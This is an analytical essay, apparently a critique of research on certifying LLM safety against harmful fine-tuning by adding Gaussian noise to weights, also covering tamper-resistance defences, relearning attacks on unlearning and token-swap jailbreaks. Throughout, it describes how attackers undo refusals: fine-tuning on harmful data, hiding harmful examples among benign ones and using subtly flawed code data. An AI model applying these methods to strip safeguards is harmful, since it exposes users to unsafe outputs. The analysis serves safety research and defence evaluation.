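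The noise required is too large even under more favourable assumptions. If all 100,000 noisy samples gave safe answers, the certified radius would be about 3.9σ, and covering the harmful run would take a noise scale of σ = 0.018, which is still three times the noise at which the coding score reaches zero. A provider that wants safety to stay above 0.8 rather than 0.5 needs σ = 0.16 to cover the same run if the smoothed score is 0.9.

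Training under noise can widen the basin. Chen and colleagues trained a model of 127 million weights this way with σ = 0.01, less than a fifth of the noise scale the harmful run requires.

A judge that marks gibberish as safe would make σ = 0.055 easy to reach. The theorem would then correctly apply, but the provider would have a safety proof for an unusable product.

### Three attackers

The theorem applies only if someone keeps the displacement small and adds fresh noise when the model answers, and an attacker who has downloaded the weights will do neither.

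Hossain and colleagues sort defences by when they act. Defences that act during or after fine-tuning need a party that controls the training, so they mainly suit commercial providers. Developers who release open weights can use only defences built into the model beforehand. Flatness can be built in this way, but the guarantee that Chen and colleagues derive from it also needs a limit on displacement and noise at the moment of use. Both require control over the model, so developers of open models can give their models a flat basin but can't obtain the guarantee.

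A hosted fine-tuning service can meet both conditions by measuring the displacement after each step, stopping at the certified radius, and answering every request with a freshly noised copy of the model. But a radius of 0.0038 allows hardly any training. The gentler of the two Alpaca runs moved the weights 65 times as far. The step size would have to be below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ for even the first Adam step to stay within the radius, which is around 200 times smaller than the step size in the longer Alpaca run.

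To keep the smoothed safety score above 0.8, a provider has to stop at 0.0013. Because the bound limits learning as strictly as forgetting, a new skill with a smoothed score of 0.1 can then rise to at most 0.2, an improvement that a customer is unlikely to pay for.

A provider could give up the guarantee and set a looser cap as a rule of thumb. Wang and colleagues list several existing defences that restrict how far fine-tuning moves the weights. The displacements in the table suggest a problem with using distance alone, because the harmful run moved the weights the least. Any cap that stops it would also stop both Alpaca runs, which moved the weights several times as far.

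Customers can also hide harmful examples among ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues trained an undefended Llama-2-7b on mixtures of Alpaca and harmful data. With 5% harmful examples, the harmfulness score rose from 5.0 to 27.5, and with 20% it reached 76.6, while the model's general ability stayed about the same. They do not report how far the weights moved, but a run on 95% ordinary data presumably moves them about as far as a run on ordinary data alone, in which case a limit on distance can't be used to distinguish the two.

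If an attacker can only write prompts, the bound reduces to the model's existing smoothed score on the benchmark prompts. It does not apply to prompts the attacker has reworded.

### Would noise on the adapter be enough?

Many people fine-tune a model by freezing its original weights and training a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A provider could add noise to only the adapter weights, which would disturb the model less and so allow a larger σ. The theorem holds for any list of numbers, so it would also apply to the adapter.

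Chen and colleagues add noise to all the weights, so their measurements do not show how large σ could be. But a short calculation suggests the larger radius would be of little use.

Take any number f that the model computes on the way to its answer, such as the margin by which it prefers "Sorry" to "Sure" as the first word of a reply. For a small change v in the weights, f changes by about g · v, where g is the gradient, the list of how strongly f responds to each weight. Noise with scale σ therefore changes f by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖g‖. A chosen move of length r changes it by at most r‖g‖. The certified radius at p = 0.9 is 1.28σ, so

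largest change in f within the radius = 1.28 σ‖g‖

No weight change within the certified radius can alter f by more than 1.28 times the amount that noise typically does.

If the gradient for the adapter weights is a tenth as long as the gradient for all the weights, the model tolerates ten times as much noise per weight, and the certified radius grows from 0.0038 to 0.038. But an attacker must also move the weights ten times as far to change f by the same amount. The ratio between the radius and that distance is unchanged, so the protection is no stronger. Honest users also have to move the weights ten times as far to teach the model anything.

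This calculation covers one number at a time and treats the model as linear, so adapters could still help in one way. If changes to the adapter weights affect refusals weakly but strongly affect the skills that customers want to teach, there is more room for useful training. The protection would then come from where the provider puts the adapter, and noise would only certify it.

Confining an attacker to an adapter does little by itself to reduce harm. Across the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.82 after harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 after harmful LoRA fine-tuning.

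### Large changes, and changes that do nothing

Besides fine-tuning a model, an attacker who holds its weights can edit them directly to weaken refusals, remove some of the weights, or attach new parts to the network. Such changes are usually far too large for the bound to cover. For example, pruning sets a model's least important weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. If the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.02, zeroing the smallest tenth of them moves a 7-billion-weight model a distance of about 38, which is 10,000 times the certified radius. Chen and colleagues cite pruning as one of the changes that large models tolerate well.

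If an attacker adds a component, the new model has more weights than the original, so the distance between them is undefined. We can define it by treating the original as if it already had the component, with all of the component's weights set to zero. But the noise test must then include those weights, and a developer cannot test in advance every component that an attacker might add.

A defense against one kind of tampering may not protect against another. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that models hardened against fine-tuning with either Wang and colleagues' method or an older one, TAR, still produce harmful output under other kinds of attack.

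Some very large changes to the weights have no effect. A language model's feed-forward layers contain thousands of units called neurons, each with weights leading in and weights leading out. Each layer adds up its neurons' contributions, so their order doesn't matter. If someone swaps two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, the model gives exactly the same answers as before.

The weights have nevertheless moved. In a model of this size, about 10,000 weights lead into and out of one neuron, so a swap changes 20,000 entries in the list. If a typical weight is about 0.02, two unrelated weights differ by about 0.028, and the displacement is

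√20,000 × 0.028 ≈ 4

Swapping two neurons in a single layer thus moves the model further than an epoch of training on Alpaca. Shuffling all the neurons in every feed-forward layer, which together hold about 5 billion of the weights, moves it by about 2,000. This is more than the distance between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the model's behavior doesn't change.

Swapping two neurons does not change the smoothed score either, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in any order. But the strong bound falls to practically zero after a single swap. Using the shortest distance to the original model over all orderings of the new model's neurons tightens the bound, and this is valid because every ordering has the same smoothed score. It only helps against shuffling, though. A short fine-tuning run leaves each neuron close to where it was, so the original order already gives the shortest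 distance.

Chen and colleagues suggest that such equivalent copies may partly explain why basins exist, because the copies might lie close enough together to fill much of the space. They leave this idea to future work. It would also have to explain the points between copies. Halfway between two copies that differ by a swap of two neurons, those neurons are identical, so the model there is different from the one at either end.

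Weight changes of equal size can also do very different amounts of damage. In 2025, Betley and colleagues published two sets of answers to the same coding requests, one with hidden security flaws and one without. A model trained on the flawed set gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B along the gradient from each set and found that safety broke down at a much shorter distance in the direction of the flawed code. General knowledge held up about equally well in both directions. Two users of a hosted service could upload these two sets and move the weights equally far, and the distance would not show which model had become unsafe.

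### Will larger models solve the problem?

Chen and colleagues expect the gap between the certified radius and the distance real fine-tuning moves the weights to close as models grow. They argue that larger models have larger basins, which increases the certified radius, and need smaller weight changes to learn something new. They predict that there will eventually be a range of distances long enough for learning and short enough for the guarantee, and that for infinitely large models all fine-tuning may fall within it. They call this the randomized smoothing regime.

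The evidence that basins grow with model size comes from six Qwen2.5 models, in which the width nearly doubles between 7 and 32 billion weights. If σ kept doubling each time the number of weights grew by that factor, and the displacements stayed as they are, a model would need about 4 trillion weights to cover the harmful run of 0.071 and about 66 trillion to cover the gentler Alpaca run. This is a wild extrapolation from two sizes in one family, so it shows only that the gap will not close soon on the present trend. Chen and colleagues ask whether basins will become easier or harder to enlarge as models grow, and they would like to see a scaling law for basin size.

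They have no measurements that test whether larger models need shorter moves. Their table of displacements includes only models with 7 billion weights. Their other fine-tuning distances are for the model with 127 million weights, and they do not compare it with a larger one. They rely instead on the theory of lazy training, which describes networks in the limit of infinite width, where training changes each weight so little that the network behaves as a linear function of its weights.

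Chen and colleagues' derivation does not quite support their proposition that the displacement goes to zero as the width grows. It bounds the displacement by √n divided by the smallest singular value of a matrix of gradients, where n is the number of training examples. The width enters only when they estimate how accurate the linear approximation is. Elsewhere they write, more carefully, that the displacement vanishes relative to the scale of the initial weights. That is a weaker statement, since the displacement can stay the same while the full weight vector gets longer.

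The guarantee depends on the ratio of displacement to σ, and the calculation about adapters applies again. In lazy training, treating the model as linear is accurate, so within a radius of 1.28σ no output can change by more than 1.28 times its standard deviation under noise, whatever the network's width. A fine-tuning run that changes an output by many times that amount is therefore outside the radius, however wide the network is.

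The bound can protect an old ability while the model learns a new skill only if noise hardly ever disturbs the old ability. Raising the new skill's smoothed score from 0.1 to 0.9 takes a displacement of at least 2.56σ. Over that distance, the bound allows an old ability with a smoothed score of 0.9 to fall to 0.10, but if the old ability starts at 0.9999, the bound still guarantees 0.88. So the regime that Chen and colleagues describe can exist, but it depends on the old ability having a very high smoothed score at the chosen noise scale. Larger models may well achieve that.

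Chen and colleagues also calculate that the distance needed for learning shrinks as √(k/d), where k is the complexity of the task and d is the number of weights. This result assumes that what a model can learn within its basin is proportional to dσ². But dσ² is the squared length of the noise, and the guarantee allows a total displacement of only a few σ, however many weights there are. If the capacity to learn depends on the total length of the move, the required distance no longer shrinks as d grows.

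The claim about infinitely large models cannot hold for all fine-tuning. By the theorem, harmful fine-tuning that lowers the smoothed safety score from 0.9 to below 0.5 must move the weights outside the certified radius. As model size goes to infinity, such attacks must therefore either stop working or remain outside the guarantee. If larger models do learn from smaller weight changes, attackers benefit from that too.

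A small trial of larger models by Hossain and colleagues gives little support to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81, but under a different attack they scored 0.88 and 0.89. Hossain and colleagues did not measure basins or displacements, so the larger models may have had wider basins without gaining any protection from them.

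Chen and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion of limitations. They write that current models are not yet fully within the regime, and that different kinds of fine-tuning still do very different amounts of damage. They say a model also needs other safety techniques where enlarging the basin isn't enough.

### Budgets in steps, data and distance

Researchers who test defences against tampering usually describe the strength of an attack by the number of training steps, the number of harmful examples and the step size. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use 1,000 harmful examples in batches of four, or 250 steps, with step sizes from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Some of their attacks use 10,000 examples.

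With Adam, one step at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ moves 7 billion weights a distance of roughly 1.7. After 250 such steps, the displacement is about 420 if they all point the same way and about 26 if they point in unrelated directions. The same method gives between 0.26 and 0.84 for the harmful run of Chen and colleagues, which moved 0.071, so these estimates may be several times too high. Even if they are a hundred times too high, the weakest attack in the tests of Wang and colleagues ends about 70 times the certified radius from its starting point. Without that correction, the attacker leaves the radius within the first four-hundredth of the first step.

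A weakness of these tests is that the defenders choose the attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. When other teams tested the defences, the best one withstood several hundred steps.

The results of Wang and colleagues also depend on the thresholds they chose. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. None of 11 attacks on their self-destructing version of Llama-2-7b met both conditions. In a separate test, they trained the defence on some categories of harm and attacked it with others. At the smallest step size, the harmfulness score rose to 11.7% and general ability stayed at 49.7%, which narrowly meets their criterion for a compromised model. The undefended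 model's harmfulness score reached 27.1% under the same attack, so the defence still helped.

Unlike these tests, the certified radius covers every weight change within the given distance, including changes made by attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But moving the weights further does not in itself take an attacker more time or effort. If a defence forces the attacker to move the weights ten times as far, they may only need to raise the step size by a factor of ten. Forcing them to use a thousand times as many training steps or harmful examples does make the attack harder, because steps take computing time and examples take effort to collect.

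## Whether tolerance to noise predicts forgetting in fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model want to add a skill without causing forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already has. The certified radius doesn't help them, because even gentle training moves the weights outside it almost immediately. Chen and colleagues conjecture that Gaussian noise gives an empirical upper bound on the harm that benign fine-tuning can do.

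If benign fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, noise of the same length has the scale σ = ‖Δ‖/√d, and the conjecture amounts to

S(θ + Δ) ≥ E[S(θ + ε)], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Unlike the theorem it resembles, this conjecture has no proof and covers only benign fine-tuning. The theorem holds for any change to the weights, including an attacker's, but for Qwen2.5-7B it is useful only up to a displacement of about 0.0038. The conjecture is supposed to hold up to 251, the largest displacement the noise test reaches, which is some 65,000 times further. It also concerns the plain score of the fine-tuned model, the one people actually run, whereas the theorem limits only the smoothed score.

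The conjecture can be tested on two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-7B and its official long-context version. The distance between their weights is 152. Noise of that length has a σ of about 0.0018, and the original model still scores 0.86 on coding problems with noise at σ = 0.002. If the conjecture is right, the long-context model should score at least about 0.86 on the same problems.

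The longer of the two Alpaca runs has a displacement of 3.14, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.00004. Noise that weak has practically no effect, so the conjecture would allow practically no forgetting if it covered this run. But it is restricted to benign data, and Alpaca is shifted data. The restriction matters because one epoch on Alpaca clearly weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7b-Chat in the tests of Qi and colleagues. If Llama moved about as far as Qwen did, noise of the same length would have left those refusals intact.

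### Why training might be gentler than noise

The argument for the conjecture is that benign training is meant to improve the model, whereas noise changes the weights at random. Training should therefore do less harm than noise that changes the weights by the same amount, so a model that survives the noise should survive the training.

The problem is in the last step. Noise does so little harm because its direction is random, which puts nearly all of its length in directions that hardly affect the output. Training has to change the output to teach the model anything, so it moves the weights in directions that do affect it.

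The linear calculation used for adapters shows how much difference this makes. Let m be the margin by which the model prefers to refuse a certain harmful request, and g the gradient of m. Noise of length r changes m by about r‖g‖/√d, while a training update of length r changes it by

c · r‖g‖

where c is the cosine of the angle between the update and g. The update therefore has c√d times as much effect as the noise. With 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so a cosine of only 0.01 makes the update roughly 840 times as effective as noise of equal length.

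A cosine of 0.01 is a very slight overlap. It could arise because training a model on Alpaca to start answering ordinary requests straight away adjusts some of the same weights that affect whether it starts answering a harmful one. The overlap is unintended, and nothing in the training data penalizes it.

Whether the overlap does harm depends on its sign. If the fine-tuning data contain refusals like those in the original safety training, the update increases m, and the model may end up safer than before. This is the best case for the conjecture, and it explains why fine-tuning on data like the original is much less of a worry. If the data contain no harmful requests, the training loss does not depend on m, and m can drift either way, so improvement on one task is not evidence that another is unharmed.

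The same point applies when the old ability is at its best and has no slope left. In the quadratic approximation, a move of length r in the direction u, a vector of length 1, raises the old loss by ½r²uᵀHu, where H is the matrix of curvatures. Noise of the same length raises it on average by ½r² · trace(H)/d. The conjecture then comes down to

uᵀHu ≤ trace(H)/d

or, in words, the curvature along the training direction must not exceed the average curvature over all directions. Take the invented network from before, with a million weights, a trace of 200 and one steep direction of curvature 100. Its average curvature is 0.0002. An update with a cosine of 0.1 to the steep direction meets a curvature of about 1, and does 5,000 times as much harm as noise of the same length.

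Far more directions have low curvature than high curvature, so a random update would usually satisfy the inequality or come close. But fine-tuning follows gradients, which are made up of directions that change the model's output, and curvature is high in the directions that change the output strongly. For an ability that shares weights with the new task, curvature along the fine-tuning update should therefore be above average.

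### The landscape along real training directions

Chen and colleagues also tested the argument empirically. They took the weight updates from benign, shifted and harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and plotted benchmark scores along the direction of each update, as they had done for random directions.

For the benign direction, they used the change in weights from the original model to its long-context version, and they found a basin there as well. This is the most direct evidence on the conjecture, and it supports it. But it comes from only one model, which was not picked at random. Alibaba chose to release it, and would be very unlikely to release a long-context version that had forgotten how to write code. Failed training runs on similar data would be a better test, if any exist, because under the conjecture there should be none at this distance.

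Along the harmful direction, only safety collapsed quickly. The same direction can therefore be almost flat for mathematics and very steep for refusals, as expected from the calculation with c. Because a fine-tuning run can harm different abilities by different amounts, a bound based on noise would have to hold for each ability separately.

The scale of the plots suits only the long-context model, whose distance of 152 corresponds to α ≈ 0.0018, well inside the plotted range. If the first plotted step is at a displacement of about 42, it is 13 times as far from the original model as the longer Alpaca run, 170 times as far as the gentler one, and nearly 600 times as far as the harmful run. The points on those two plots then represent models that nobody trained, far out on a straight line through the trained one. They show how steep the direction is, but not whether the Alpaca model itself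 lost anything.

Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure coding answers allow a better controlled comparison, because both sets respond to the same requests and hardly differ in subject or style. Safety still broke down much sooner along the insecure direction.

This partly supports the idea behind the conjecture, because well-intentioned data did less damage to safety at the same distance. But it also shows that the conjecture would be hard to apply, because a provider relying on it must know in advance that a data set is benign. Insecure code contains no harmful requests or instructions for crime, so a reviewer who isn't looking for security flaws could easily pass it. If the provider has to train on the data to find out whether it is benign, the noise test hasn't predicted the outcome. The conjecture also risks becoming circular if any run that turns out badly is counted as not having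 been benign.

### Training a model to tolerate noise

If tolerance to noise protects against forgetting, models that tolerate more noise should forget less. Chen and colleagues tested this with a training method they call GO, which adds Gaussian noise to the weights at every step.

The idea is to calculate the gradient at a noisy copy θ + ε and use it to update the weights θ. With fresh noise each time, the average of these gradients is the gradient of the smoothed loss:

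E[∇L(θ + ε)] = ∇E[L(θ + ε)]

Over many steps, the method minimizes the average loss of the noisy copies rather than the loss of the model itself. SAM instead minimizes the loss under an approximately worst-case change to the weights. It needs one gradient to find that change and another to update the model, while the method with a single random draw per step needs only the update gradient.

They trained a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights in this way and compared it with one trained by AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Then they fine-tuned both models and measured how much the original loss rose.

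| Training method | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.94 | 3.49 | 0.55 |
| GO | 2.97 | 3.37 | 0.40 |

The GO model starts with a slightly higher loss than the AdamW model but ends with a lower one, as its loss rises by about a quarter less. Perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss, rises from 18.9 to 32.8 for AdamW and from 19.5 to 29.1 for GO. It can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

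This is the paper's best evidence that noise tolerance is related to forgetting, because the experimenters changed the tolerance directly rather than comparing models that happened to differ in it. The gain after fine-tuning, 0.12, is four times the drop beforehand, so the GO model having less to lose doesn't fully explain the result.

The experiment doesn't test safety, though, because a small GPT-2 has no refusals to forget. It measures how well the model predicts text. Chen and colleagues reject likelihood as a measure of basins, and by their standard some of the forgetting in this experiment may be only a change in wording. The loss also isn't limited to values between 0 and 1, so the strong bound doesn't apply, and the experiment tests the conjecture but not the theorem.

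### A closer look at the comparison

A more detailed table in the appendix lists how the loss rises with distance, under both noise and fine-tuning, for models trained with AdamW, SAM, GO and dropout. Chen and colleagues interpret it as showing a strict correspondence between the two, so that a model that tolerates more noise also forgets less.

Models that tolerate noise better mostly forget less. However, one model trained with dropout seems to tolerate noise better than the AdamW model, yet it forgets more. The comparison is uncertain because the table has labelling errors. A row that starts at a loss of 3.06 is labelled with a dropout rate (the share of the network switched off) of 0.4, but it probably belongs to the model with a rate of 0.1. Even so, this looks like an exception to a strict correspondence between noise tolerance and forgetting.

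SAM also does better than GO in some of the comparisons, which suggests that average tolerance to noise isn't all that matters for forgetting, since GO trains for it directly. SAM trains for something closer to the worst case. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that is neither random nor the worst possible, so either method could plausibly do better, depending on how steep that direction is.

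The distances matter more than the order. As printed, the distances for fine-tuning are in units a hundred times smaller than those for noise, so a weight change from fine-tuning does far more harm than noise of the same length. For example, if fine-tuning raises the loss by some amount in a hundredth of the distance that noise needs, then in the quadratic approximation the curvature along the fine-tuning direction is 10,000 times the average.

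An upper bound requires the reverse. Chen and colleagues could answer that the conjecture doesn't cover this experiment because the fine-tuning data were shifted rather than benign, but then the experiment with GO isn't evidence for the conjecture either. It does support the weaker but useful claim that, of two models trained in different ways, the one that tolerates more noise will usually forget less. That claim can hold even if noise does less harm than fine-tuning, as long as models harmed more by noise also tend to be harmed more by fine-tuning.

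### When longer training makes a model fragile

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence for the weaker claim, though it addresses a different question: whether more pre-training always gives a better model in the end. The study used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, whose developers also published copies from earlier stages of training. Training text is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

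Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B performed better the more tokens it had been trained on. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a data set for training assistants, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pre-training gave no overall benefit for this purpose. Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint, so the decline can't be explained by a learning rate that suited only the earlier ones.

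To find out why, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then either added Gaussian noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models. The noise had a fixed size for each part of the network, based on the spread of its initial random weights. For a given amount of noise, the rise in perplexity on ordinary web text grew steadily with the length of pre-training. The same happened with fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code and question answering.

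In these experiments, forgetting and sensitivity to noise rise together, as the weaker claim predicts, though Springer and colleagues were not trying to defend that claim. They trained a separate small model from scratch for each number of tokens, so the length of pre-training is the only deliberate difference between models of the same size. But longer training changes many things, and it could increase both forgetting and sensitivity to noise without one causing the other. The GO experiment doesn't have this problem.

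Choosing the learning rate that gives the best result on the new task might keep forgetting under control, since a fragile model might need only a smaller rate. In the small models, this tuning helped in some cases but not in others. With long enough pre-training, perplexity on web text still got worse after fine-tuning on GSM8K, Python code and two classification tasks. The result on the new task also got worse for one of those classification tasks and for a third. Smaller steps reduce forgetting but also reduce what the model learns, and the same trade-off makes the certified radius hard to use.

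### A model small enough to solve

Springer and colleagues also worked through the full mathematics of one case, in which a network multiplies its input by two m × m matrices, W₂ and then W₁, and has to learn a given matrix A. This matrix consists of m separate features with strengths s₁ > s₂ > … > s_m. Earlier work had shown that such a network, starting from small weights, learns the features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s².

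Now add noise with standard deviation γ to every entry of both matrices. The average loss becomes

‖W₁W₂ − A‖² + mγ²(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) + a constant

The middle term is the damage, and it grows with the size of the weights. Each feature that the network has learned adds s to the squared length of either matrix, so learning one more feature changes the loss of the noisy network by

2mγ²s − s² = (2mγ² − s)s

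For m = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2mγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy loss by 3, while learning a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Both features lower the loss without noise. Once training reaches features weaker than 0.5, all further training lowers the loss without noise but raises the noisy loss.

Forgetting works similarly. Suppose the new task uses the same features but with different strengths. Fine-tuning changes each learned feature from its old strength to the new one, which raises the loss on the old task by the square of the difference. A feature the network hasn't learned yet stays at zero and doesn't add to this loss, so a network that has learned more features can forget more.

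In this model, sensitivity to noise and forgetting have a common cause, the number of learned features. But the damage from noise depends only on the old features, while the damage from fine-tuning depends on how far the new task differs from the old one. In the benign case, the two tasks need the same strengths, so fine-tuning does no harm however sensitive the network is to noise, and the conjecture holds.

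The relationship between tolerance to noise and forgetting breaks down as soon as the features' strengths differ. Suppose the network has learned n of m features, all with strength s. A small fine-tuning step of length r that changes these strengths raises the old loss by 2r²s, while noise of the same total length raises it by r²sn/m. Fine-tuning therefore does 2m/n times as much harm as noise. This ratio is at least 2, because n can't exceed m. For a network that has learned 10 features out of 100, it is 20, because most of the noise falls on features the network hasn't learned yet. So even in a model where tolerance to noise and forgetting go together, the harm from noise is not an upper bound on the harm from a shifted task.

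### Do basins widen or shrink during training?

Chen and colleagues report that basins widen during training, while Springer and colleagues find that models become more sensitive to the same noise the longer they train. These results may describe different stages of training and different quantities, which would explain why they seem to conflict.

Suppose a model's loss is 4.0 early in training, 3.0 later on and 2.8 at the end, and a fixed amount of noise adds 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. The increase from noise grows throughout, but the noisy model's loss falls from 4.1 to 3.3 and then rises to 3.7. If we measure the basin by how much noise it takes to push the loss past a fixed level, say 3.5, the basin grows at first and then shrinks. Springer and colleagues found the same U-shape in the noisy loss of their small models, and the turning point came earlier with stronger noise.

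Benchmarks also differ from perplexity in that they score each answer 0 or 1. Longer training may raise the probability of a correct answer from, say, 0.6 to 0.99, after which it takes more noise to change the answer. Perplexity could become more sensitive to noise over the same period. The basin would then appear to widen when measured by benchmark scores, while perplexity would show the model becoming fragile. For refusals, the benchmark is the more relevant measure.

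It isn't clear how much of this applies to large models. For OLMo-1B, the harm from further training appeared above 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 tokens per weight. Under the same conditions, Springer and colleagues did not find it in the 7-billion-weight version with up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per weight. They leave open whether larger models would show the effect with more data. If the turning point grew in proportion to the number of weights, it would come at around 17.5 trillion tokens for a 7-billion-weight model, and Llama-3-8B, with 15 trillion, would be just short of it.

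A developer who wants a wide basin can't count on getting one by training for longer. Chen and colleagues expect larger models to be more robust, but larger models are usually trained on more data, and size and data could have opposite effects on robustness.

### Defences that flatten the loss

Several groups have used flatness to make safety training harder to undo, without going through Gaussian noise. They differ in which loss they flatten.

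In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) designed a defence for hosted fine-tuning services, where the provider controls the training. The defence flattens the loss on harmful answers. This loss is high in a safe model, because harmful answers are improbable, and an attacker trains on harmful examples to lower it. If the loss is nearly flat around the model's weights, each harmful example produces only a small gradient, so the attack needs more training steps.

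The provider applies this during safety training. When a customer's data arrive, a further step gives more weight to examples that look benign than to those that look harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested the combination on a mix of school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 20% harmful examples. With larger data sets, the model learned more mathematics but also became more harmful. The researchers also varied the number of epochs and the learning rate, and report better results than earlier defences across several data sets and types of model.

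Measurements in *Antibody* show that flattening has its intended effect: before fine-tuning begins, harmful examples produce smaller gradients than benign ones. If a harmful example's gradient were a tenth the size of a benign one's, for instance, harmful examples making up 20% of the data would supply only about 2.4% of the total gradient length. After ordinary safety training, harmful examples still produce large gradients, so they strongly influence how fine-tuning changes the model.

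This advantage depends on the mix of harmful and benign examples. If all the data is harmful, all the gradients are small, but Adam still takes steps of about the same length. An attacker who has downloaded the weights could therefore train on harmful data alone, and the flatness would hinder them little, or they could raise the learning rate. The defence also relies on harmful gradients being small, which is measured only at the start of fine-tuning. As the benign examples move the weights, the model may leave the flat region.

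The flatness in this defence also has a different purpose from a σ-basin. A σ-basin for safety means that the model still refuses after a random change to its weights, while a flat harmful loss means that the attacker's examples produce only a small gradient. A model could have a wide σ-basin and still give the attacker a large gradient, which is roughly the case for Qwen2.5-7B.

Other groups apply SAM to unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model. The usual attack on unlearning is relearning, a brief fine-tuning that brings the removed knowledge back. SAM trains the model so that the removal survives an approximately worst-case change to the weights within a small distance. Relearning deliberately changes the weights in a damaging direction, so SAM matches the threat more closely than training against noise does.

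*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) compares SAM with other ways of smoothing the loss. Smoothing generally improved robustness, and SAM was particularly effective against relearning. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses the same approach on models that take images and text, to remove hallucinations (false statements about what a picture shows) so that later training doesn't bring them back.

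None of these defences has a certified radius, and the evidence for them is experimental. Tests by Hossain and colleagues showed that such results depend heavily on how long and how hard the testers tried. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* also reports that models trained with SAM hold up better against jailbreak prompts, although a prompt does not change the weights.

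## What the bound covers when an attacker changes the prompt

A jailbreak prompt changes the output of the model's first layer without changing any weights. For one narrow kind of prompt change, a change to the first layer's weights could have had the same effect. Chen and colleagues use this equivalence to extend their bound from fine-tuning to jailbreak prompts.

### Swapping one token for another

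A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens. The model's first layer then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix W, which has one column of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. That column is the token's embedding, and it is the only information later layers receive about which token it was.

Suppose a prompt contains the word "big" and an attacker replaces it with "large". Later layers now get the column for "large" in that place. They would get exactly the same numbers if the attacker kept the old prompt and copied the column for "large" over the column for "big". The displacement from this weight change is the distance between the two columns.

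Theorem 4.5 puts this distance into the strong bound. Let the attacker swap k tokens, and write wᵢ for the embedding of the i-th old token and wᵢ′ for the embedding of its replacement. The combined distance is

D = √(‖w₁ − w₁′‖² + … + ‖w_k − w_k′‖²)

and if p is the smoothed score on the original prompts, then

smoothed score on the new prompts ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

For a single harmful prompt, the smoothed score is the chance that a noisy copy of the model answers it safely, and Chen and colleagues ask whether this chance stays above 0.5. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, it stays above 0.5 if D is below about 0.0038. This limit applies to all token swaps combined, so if an attacker swaps 20 tokens, all equally far from their replacements, each pair must be less than 0.0009 apart to stay within it.

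### How far apart are two tokens?

Each token embedding in Qwen2.5-7B consists of 3,584 numbers. If a typical number is about 0.02 in size, the embeddings of two unrelated tokens are about 0.028 × √3,584 ≈ 1.7 apart. Swapping one such token for the other would move the embedding about 440 times farther than the bound covers.

Chen and colleagues plot a histogram of the distances between token embeddings but do not give the distance for any particular pair. They write that a word with a leading space and the same word without one are separate tokens that often lie close together, as do some punctuation marks and special markers. They expect the bound to cover swaps within such pairs, but concede that only a small fraction of all swaps have so little effect on the output.

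Even similar embeddings may be farther apart than the limit allows. If all 3,584 entries of two embeddings were near 0.02 and each pair of corresponding entries differed by one bfloat16 rounding step, the distance would be 0.0073, nearly twice the limit. Smaller entries have finer rounding steps, so some embeddings may still be within the limit, but their entries would have to agree almost to the last digit.

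Covering a distance of 1.7 with p = 0.9 would require a noise scale σ of about 1.3, more than 200 times the scale at which the coding score of Qwen2.5-7B reaches zero. Since a swap changes only the embedding matrix, a provider could add noise to that matrix alone, and the model would probably tolerate a larger σ.

But noise that protects against a token swap, such as "start" for "stop", also makes the two tokens hard to tell apart. Suppose their embeddings are 1.28σ apart, the most that the bound allows at p = 0.9. Given one of the two with noise added, the best possible classifier picks the nearer embedding and is right only Φ(0.64), or about 74%, of the time. At p = 0.9999 the bound allows a distance of 3.7σ, and the same classifier is right 97% of the time. A real model, however, has to distinguish each token from about 150,000 others.

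### What the equivalence assumes

A copied column affects every occurrence of its token, so if "the" appears five times in a prompt and the attacker changes only one, no copied column produces the same result.

The noise causes a subtler problem because each column gets its own random numbers. If an attacker replaces "cat" with "dog" in a prompt that already contains "dog", the real model uses the same noisy column for both words, while the model with the copied column uses two columns with different noise. The equivalence is exact only if each distinct token in the prompt gets a different replacement and no replacement is already in the prompt.

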